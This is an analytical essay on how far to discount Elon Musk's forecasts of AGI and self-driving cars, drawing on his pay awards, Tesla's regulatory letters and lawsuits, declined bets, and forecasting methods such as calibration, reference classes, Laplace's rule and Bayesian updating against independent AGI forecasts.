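A company that expected its next model to be AGI, and thought more computing power would get it there sooner, would have a strong reason to keep those chips. The deal is therefore some evidence that SpaceX didn't expect xAI to reach AGI within months. The evidence is weak because SpaceX wrote that it had enough capacity left for its own models, and because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok 5.

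### Musk's pay

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give Musk shares worth about $1 trillion. It has 12 parts, and for each one Tesla must reach both a market value target and a business target. One business target is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, and Musk has ten years to meet it.

In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and in April 2025 he predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. If the second prediction had been right, Tesla might have met the pay plan's robotaxi target about a year after the vote, but the plan allows until 2035. If Tesla met the target only then, the delay factor for the 2019 promise would be about 13.

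The ten years are a limit, so they don't show that Tesla's directors expected robotaxis to take until 2035. Musk's previous Tesla award, from 2018, also allowed ten years, and Tesla reached all of its targets in about five. Musk also benefits from a generous limit, however soon he expects to succeed. But the plan does show that the directors weren't prepared to make his pay depend on the dates he was giving the public.

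Musk will receive a billion SpaceX shares if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Another 302 million shares depend on further market values and on data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. At the expected offering price of $135, the two awards would be worth about $176 billion. Neither award's conditions include AGI or Macrohard, and SpaceX's summary gives no deadline for the colony.

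Musk loses little under these awards if he fails. He forgoes shares he hasn't yet earned, but he can already vote the SpaceX shares. The awards are better evidence of what the two boards want him to work on than of when anyone expects him to succeed.

### What Tesla told California

In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. But Tesla's lawyers were telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in letters that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving made the cars autonomous. The letters became public in March.

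According to the DMV's notes of a call that month, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said the system was at Level 2. Tesla's staff said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they couldn't say whether the software would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. They thought Tesla could claim a higher level only when drivers had to intervene just once every one or two million miles.

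Tesla had a reason to understate what its software could do, because California requires permits and regular reports from companies that test autonomous cars and exempts Level 2 systems. But the staff's account was also correct. The software in customers' cars was still at Level 2 in December 2026, almost six years later. An outsider who read the notes in 2021 would have made a better forecast than one who listened only to Musk.

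Judging from the notes, Musk arrived at the date by extending a recent rate of progress. He argued for AGI by 2025 in the same way, citing the growth in AI hardware. This method fails when the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved.

### The investors' lawsuit

In February 2023 Tesla investors sued the company in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, alleging that Tesla and Musk had committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. To win such a case, investors generally have to show that a statement about something important was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused them to lose money.

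The judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Puffery covers claims like "our technology is amazing" but not claims that someone can check, such as "our technology passed this test on Tuesday". The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could still file an amended complaint.

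A 1995 law separately protects specific forecasts. A public company isn't liable to investors for a forecast if it labels the statement as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. An executive who sincerely predicts an unrealistic date is therefore fairly safe. The rule doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a wrong date in SpaceX's prospectus carried more legal risk than one on a Tesla earnings call. This may partly explain the prospectus's caution.

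A court ruled that statements by Musk were puffery, meaning that a sensible investor would give them almost no weight. Tesla's own lawyers had asked for that ruling. It applies only to the statements in that case. The judge ruled before any trial, so nobody had tested whether investors had in fact relied on Musk.

A forecast can be unreliable without being puffery. Musk's prediction of "complete autonomy in approximately two years" was specific enough to check, and it turned out to be wrong. The rule on forecasts would protect a date like that even if investors had good reason to believe it, so a company's win under that rule is not evidence that its forecasts are worthless.

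### Buyers and the name of the software

Tesla has done worse in disputes about what it told customers. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed California buyers of Full Self-Driving to sue as a group over Tesla's claim that their cars already had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The legal protection for forecasts did not help Tesla because the claim described the cars it was selling. The judge did not decide whether Tesla had misled the buyers.

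California's DMV had accused Tesla of false advertising. In December 2025 an administrative judge agreed that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to advertise its cars there.

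These outcomes are compatible with the investors' defeat because the law protects car buyers more than investors. Courts assume that investors can discount an executive's enthusiasm, but a car buyer may reasonably suppose that a product called "Full Self-Driving" drives itself. Most people who hear Musk predict AGI are in neither group, since they have bought nothing because of the predicted date, and no court will rule on how much they should believe.

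### The bets Musk did not take

A bet gives a forecaster a direct way to put a cost on being wrong, and Gary Marcus has offered Musk several.

| When | Marcus's side of the bet | Stake | Musk's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2022 | No AGI by 2029 | $100,000, then $500,000 | None |
| April 2024 | No AI smarter than the smartest humans by the end of 2025 | $1 million, then $10 million | None |

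Marcus first offered Musk a $100,000 bet after Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus named five things he expected AI would still be unable to do that year. VentureBeat reported that others soon offered to match his $100,000, and by 3 June Wadhwa and Marcus were offering $500,000. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell suggested recording the wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions, and Marcus agreed in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* to bet if Musk would.

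In 2024 Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. According to Marcus, the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the offer and got no answer. That October Musk told a conference in Riyadh that AI would be able to do anything a human can, "possibly within the next year or two". Marcus responded that his $1 million offer still stood, Mind Matters reported.

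Musk could have had reasons to ignore the $10 million bet even if he believed his prediction. If by "probably" he meant a 70% chance of such an AI by the end of 2025, the bet at even odds would have been worth $4 million to him on average, a trivial sum for someone with a fortune of well over $100 billion. Accepting would also have given a persistent critic a great deal of publicity, invited more challenges, and perhaps led to a long argument about whether some new model counted as AGI.

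One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market, which put the chance that Musk would decline the offer at 93%. Because his silence was so widely expected, it is weak evidence about whether he was sincere about his date. Suppose an observer accepted the market's figure and began with a 50% belief that Musk was sincere. Even if an insincere Musk was certain to decline, a sincere one must have had an 86% chance of declining too, so his silence should lower the observer's belief by no more than about 4 percentage points, to 46%.

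Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either, because the claim was so strong that it was almost certain to be false. Musk would have lost. Accepting the bet would have been better evidence of whether Musk believed his forecast than declining it, because a man who doubted his own forecast probably wouldn't stake $10 million and his reputation on it.

The difficulty of agreeing on terms is a weaker excuse, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on theirs later in 2024 by listing their ten tasks and leaving the verdict to judges. Musk could have proposed a similar arrangement or a different test, but he didn't reply. The 2022 bet might have suited him better. It would still have three years to run, and AI's progress since then would have greatly improved his chances of winning.

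## How far to discount the predictions

Musk has accepted none of Marcus's bets on AGI, and no court will rule on Musk's predicted dates, so listeners have to decide for themselves how much weight to give his predictions. Psychologists and planners have studied similar problems since the 1970s. Their methods suggest that Musk's latest prediction, that AI will do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, should barely change a listener's own estimate.

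### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts with stated probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of them from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events the experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain didn't happen. Experts who often appeared in the media were worse calibrated than their less famous colleagues.

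A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also has to discriminate, by giving higher probabilities on the days when it rains.

Listeners can easily correct for a forecaster's overconfidence if the predictions she is surer of come true more often. If a friend's "certainly" comes true 60% of the time and her "probably" 30%, they can read the words as those percentages. They can't do this with Musk, because he missed all six of the settled driving predictions that he said he was confident or certain about. He also gives too few numerical probabilities for anyone to measure his calibration. If his 99% forecast for self-driving in 2027 fails, that will be evidence of overconfidence, because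 a well-calibrated forecaster's 99% forecasts fail only one time in a hundred. If it comes true, it will be little evidence of good calibration, because overconfident forecasters are often right too.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. People usually think through the steps of a project and add up the time for each, an approach Kahneman later called the inside view. They neglect the outside view, which starts from how long comparable projects took.

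Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In the 1970s he was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. The members estimated they needed 18 to 30 more months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team finished eight years later.

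Asking for a pessimistic date doesn't fully solve the problem. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported an experiment with students who were finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 56. Musk also gave a pessimistic date at Davos, "no later than next year", so it isn't a safe upper limit.

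Tesla's staff told California's regulators that Musk extrapolates from recent trends. This method has the same weakness as the inside view, because it leaves out problems that nobody has found yet.

### Reference classes

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, measures how far each one exceeded its estimate, and uses the spread to adjust the new estimate. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost about 45% more than planned on average. According to his 2004 figures for British planners, a rail project needed 40% added to its budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance.

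Flyvbjerg doubted that honest optimism explained all of these overruns, because promoters who understate a project's cost are more likely to get it funded. A planner can make the same correction whether the error is honest or deliberate, which helps with Musk because outsiders can't tell how far he believes his own dates.

The hardest part of the procedure is choosing the reference class, because different classes lead to different discounts. Musk's prediction about AI belongs with his predictions about cars, his earlier predictions about AI, and other people's bold predictions about AI.

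### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out a simple rule for using a past record to estimate the probability that the next case will be a hit. The rule is (hits + 1) / (cases + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. It follows from assuming that every hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before there is any evidence. With no cases it gives 50%, and with many cases it comes close to the observed hit rate.

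| Reference class | Hits | Cases | Chance for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's driving predictions, as the list's editors marked them | 2 | 34 | 8% |
| The same, counting the 2024 Cybercab prediction as a hit | 3 | 34 | 11% |
| Deadline years for full autonomy | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| Driving predictions grouped by subject | 2 | 9 | 27% |
| Musk's separate AGI deadlines | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Well-known AI predictions by various people | 1 | 5 | 29% |

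The first two rows count each driving prediction separately, although many of them depended on the same event. In March 2018, November 2018 and February 2019, Musk gave the end of 2019 as a deadline, and all three predictions failed because Tesla's software wasn't ready by then. Counting them as three mistakes instead of one makes the record look more conclusive than it is.

Counting deadline years reduces this problem. Musk's predictions of full autonomy had deadlines in every year from 2017 to 2023 and in 2025, which gives eight failures and a 10% chance. These failures are still not fully independent, because if the software was many years from ready in 2018, the predictions for 2019 and 2020 were almost certain to fail too.

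The higher figures in the table come mostly from small samples. None of Musk's AGI deadlines has been a hit, but with only two cases the rule's estimate stays fairly close to its starting point of 50%. The last row uses AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that selects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, including Musk's claim about the end of 2025. It marked only one as a hit, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

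A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. Someone who predicts only sunrises will have a perfect record, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, so a fair comparison tests forecasters on the same questions. Musk makes ambitious predictions, and a cautious forecaster who avoided those subjects would have a better record without having better judgement.

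Laplace also used sunrises as an example. The rule gives very high odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he noted that the odds are far higher for someone who understands why it rises. The rule is meant for people who know nothing except the count. Anyone who also knows what AI can do should use that knowledge, so 8% or 10% is a poor estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, though it is a reasonable estimate of how often Musk's predictions of this kind come true on time.

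### What a "next year" is worth

To judge a new prediction, a listener needs to know how much more often the speaker makes such a prediction when it is true than when it is false. This is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines it with what the listener believed beforehand, called the prior.

Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI will surpass everyone next year at 10%. In 1,000 situations like the present one, it would do so in 100 and not in the other 900. Suppose also that a speaker predicts "next year" in 95% of the cases where it happens and 90% of the cases where it doesn't. The speaker would then make 95 correct predictions and 810 false ones. Of these 905 predictions, 10.5% would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 10.5%.

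A more selective speaker might also say "next year" in 95% of the true cases but in only 30% of the false ones. That would still give 95 correct predictions but only 270 false alarms, so 26% of the speaker's predictions (95 of 365) would be right. Both speakers sound equally sure and nearly always predict the event when it is coming, so the only difference is how often they predict it when it isn't.

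The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 95/90 (about 1.06) for the first speaker and 95/30 (about 3.2) for the second. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of 9, so the speaker could raise a false alarm in no more than about one in ten of the cases where the claim is false.

Musk's record of predicting self-driving cars resembles the first speaker's. In eight of the nine years from 2017 to 2025, he had predicted full autonomy by the end of that year and it didn't come, a false-alarm rate of 89%.

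His AGI record is less extreme. From 2020 to 2023 he gave dates several years away, and he first named the following year in 2024. That made one false alarm in five years, a rate of 20%, so his move from 2029 to 2025 deserved some attention. But five years are too few to establish a rate, and in both 2025 and 2026 he mentioned the current or the following year. His driving predictions changed in a similar way. In 2014 he gave a date nine years away, and he later set a new deadline almost every year. By August 2026 the 90% example probably described him better than the 30% one.

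Repeating a prediction adds very little evidence that it is true. A listener who heard the more selective speaker say "next year" twice, and multiplied the odds by 3.2 each time, would go from 10% to about 53%. That would be correct only if the speaker had reconsidered the question from scratch each time. Someone who said "next year" on Monday will almost certainly say it again on Friday, whether or not it is true. Ten newspapers reporting the same post also add very little evidence beyond the post itself.

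### Setting a statement aside

A listener who finds a prediction from Musk uninformative should ignore it rather than count it as evidence that the event is not coming. Under Bayes' rule, it would be evidence against the event only if he made the prediction less often when it was true than when it was false. For example, if he said "next year" in 80% of true cases and 90% of false ones, hearing it would lower a 10% estimate to 9%. But there is no good reason to think that the approach of AGI would make Musk less likely to predict it.

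Musk's record of false alarms makes his predictions unreliable, but it is no evidence that AGI is far off. He promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and Tesla had none that year. Anyone who had concluded from this that driverless taxis were still far away would have been wrong, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

When someone habitually predicts that an event is imminent, a year without that prediction can be more informative than another repetition of it. The speaker in the first example fails to say "next year" in 5% of the cases where it would be true and 10% of the cases where it would be false, so a year in which he doesn't say it should lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. If Musk began to predict AGI for the 2030s, that would be reason to expect a longer wait. His admission that Grok trailed two rivals also deserves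 attention, because it isn't something he says regardless of the facts.

### Multiplying the wait

Another way to correct Musk's dates is to use a delay factor, which is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. In October 2015 he said that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years, or 36 months. Tesla's first rides without an employee in the car came 123 months later, which gives a delay factor of about 3.4. In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis within 15 months. The same first rides came 81 months after that promise, which gives a factor of 5.4.

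On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level within 16 months. Multiplying that by 3.4 gives about 54 months, which ends in March 2031, and multiplying it by 5.4 gives about 86 months, which ends in November 2033. If he is as wrong about AI as he was about cars, AI will reach that level between 2031 and 2033.

The date this method gives has almost no connection with AI. It would be the same if progress in AI had stopped in September or doubled in speed. But if Musk had spoken more boldly and said six months instead of 16, the method would give 2028 or 2029. A listener who has decided that Musk's date carries almost no information can't then use it as the main input of a calculation.

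The result also depends on which of Musk's predictions is used. In July 2020 he expected vastly superhuman AI within five years, and multiplying those five years by the same two factors gives 2037 and 2047. The method is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, but it shows how large his errors have been. It works better for his own companies' projects, because those dates at least reflect a plan.

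### Whether the driving record applies to AI

There are good reasons to think that Musk's record on self-driving is a guide to his AGI predictions. He often makes the two sets of predictions in the same words, and he argues from recent progress in both cases. His AGI dates have slipped since 2024 at about the same rate as his self-driving dates did from 2015 to 2023. He also has a similar financial interest, because belief in AGI gives investors a reason to buy SpaceX's shares, as belief in robotaxis did with Tesla's.

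The situations also differ, most importantly because Musk's driving predictions were nearly all about Tesla, while any company can make his general predictions about AI come true. If five companies each had a 10% chance of building the AI he predicts by some date, and their chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. Having several companies try helps less than this, because they use similar methods and chips and would tend to get stuck on the same problems.

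Errors also matter less in most digital work than on the road. A car that fails once in a thousand trips is too dangerous to run without a driver, but a programmer can use an agent whose work is good half the time and discard the rest. AI companies can therefore sell unreliable systems and use the money to improve them. This is a strong reason to expect AI to spread faster than driverless cars did, but a weaker defence of Musk's August prediction, because "anything digital" includes payroll, medical records and other work in which even rare mistakes are serious.

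Outsiders can also measure progress in AI without relying on Musk, using time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete), forecasting contests and proofs that a computer can check. The public had little to judge Tesla's self-driving software by except videos and promises, because Tesla didn't have to file California's reports on autonomous cars.

Many independent forecasters have made the opposite mistake to Musk's by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054.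 Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that its own model had solved one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd was also too cautious, though he expected more than most. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

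Todd says the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. That is a delay factor of 1 to 3, well below those for Musk's driving predictions. Applying it to Musk's August prediction would put the deadline between the end of 2027 and August 2030. But the next steps recently predicted for AI companies were mostly easier than "anything digital", and the last steps towards that goal may take longer, as they did with self-driving cars.

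Another comparison is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July, and in August their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, put it at 70% to 90%. A pace of 65% corresponds to a delay factor of about 1.5, and a pace of 90% to about 1.1.

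The driving record is therefore good evidence of how freely Musk gives near dates for hard research problems, and it helps a listener decide how much to trust another such date. But it is poor evidence of how long the problems in AI will take to solve, since other companies are also working on them and have recently beaten most forecasts.

Predictions by the heads of rival companies don't independently confirm Musk's dates either. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These executives know their systems well, but they gain if investors expect AGI soon. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tried to restate it precisely enough to test, and considered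 it unlikely to come true.

### What independent forecasters expect

Forecasters who don't sell AI are the obvious source of an alternative to Musk's date for AGI, though they each define the term differently.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, for comparison | August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
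| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | One system passes a long, hostile conversation test and several others, including a physical one | April 2030 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
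| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

The AI Futures Project has the definition closest to Musk's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call such a system "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" and say it could automate all white-collar work. They use the same deadline as Musk, before 2028. These forecasters, who have no AI products to sell, consider his August prediction roughly as likely as not, while he made it without hedging.

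Their forecast assumes that governments and companies don't slow AI enough to prevent the predicted outcome. If there were a 20% chance of such a slowdown, a 50% forecast would fall to 40%. In August the most optimistic member of the group gave a 50% chance that AI researchers of the kind in the table would arrive before 2029, and by November all of them thought 2027 likely. The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which outsiders can't fully check. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. Because one report changed the forecast so much, later evidence could change it back.

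AI Futures Project explains its revisions and has moved its dates both earlier and later. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had promised to update in both directions, according to the subtitle.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* combines the estimates of about 1,900 people, and in late 2026 it gave a date of 15 April 2030. According to the copy of the rules in Manifold's question of the same name, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement makes this definition harder to meet than Musk's, which leaves out physical work.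 In other respects it is easier to meet, because a system could pass without beating the best human professionals.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a page for a less demanding question, listed June 2033 as the date for general AI in late October 2025. That forecast moved about three years earlier in a little over a year, while Musk's date for AI smarter than any human moved later. Musk and the Metaculus forecasters now disagree much less than they did, mostly because the forecasters have changed their minds.

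The single date is also the median of a wide range. Earlier in 2026 the Metaculus median was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That implies a chance of just under 25% by the end of 2027. The median has moved about seven months earlier since then, so the chance is probably around 25% now.

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. But they didn't expect a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2116. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defines both in terms of machines that work better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year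 gap suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with biased selection and respondents' tendency to stay close to numbers they have already heard. The 2023 survey also predates the proofs of 2026. A newer survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title continues "sooner than we thought", collected its answers in 2024, which was still before AI's largest advances in mathematics.

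These forecasts are less independent than they look. Metaculus users, for example, list the AI Futures Project's November update among the reasons to expect general AI sooner. Still, the forecasts give a listener three possible priors for general AI arriving by the end of 2027: 10% from the 2023 survey, about 25% from Metaculus, and about 50% from the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The next table applies Bayes' rule to each.

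| Prior | After "next year" from a speaker who says it in 90% of false cases | After "next year" from a speaker who says it in 30% of false cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 26% |
| 25% | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 51% | 76% |

If Musk resembles the first speaker, his statement adds about one percentage point at most, while the choice of prior makes a difference of 40 points. A listener learns far more from examining why the AI Futures Project and Metaculus disagree than from his statement. Some of the forecasters had presumably read his August post before they gave their estimates, so even the small adjustment might count the post twice.

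The 2023 figure deserves the least weight because it is the oldest and the field has since moved faster than its authors expected. That leaves a chance of about 25% to 50% that something close to Musk's prediction comes true, though the definitions and the chance of a slowdown are very uncertain. This range is far above the 8% or 10% that Laplace's rule gives based on his record of self-driving predictions, but still well short of the near-certainty his wording implies.

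### Macrohard

Macrohard needs a separate estimate from Musk's AGI predictions, because it succeeds only if xAI builds it. If OpenAI or Anthropic built a software company run by AI, that wouldn't count as Macrohard succeeding.

Musk's record applies much more directly to Macrohard than to his AGI predictions. He controls the project, and when his companies have had to solve a research problem, they have often taken several times as long as he said. Grok 5, also from xAI, has already taken more than three times as long as he first predicted. But he has given almost no dates for Macrohard that could be adjusted for this record.

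Progress elsewhere would help Macrohard, since xAI could copy rivals' methods or pay to use their models. But AI must become able to run a software company, and xAI must also succeed in building one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to run a small software company by the end of 2027, and a 25% chance that xAI will have built one by then if AI can. The chance of a working Macrohard is then 15%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the chance of success will always be lower than the chance that the technology is ready.

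For the same reason, Musk could more easily make an informative prediction about Macrohard than about AGI. If he gave a date a few months away for a Macrohard product that already worked in trials, it would deserve weight, as his date for Cybercab production did. Another statement that AI will soon be able to do everything might be true, but it shouldn't be given much weight.
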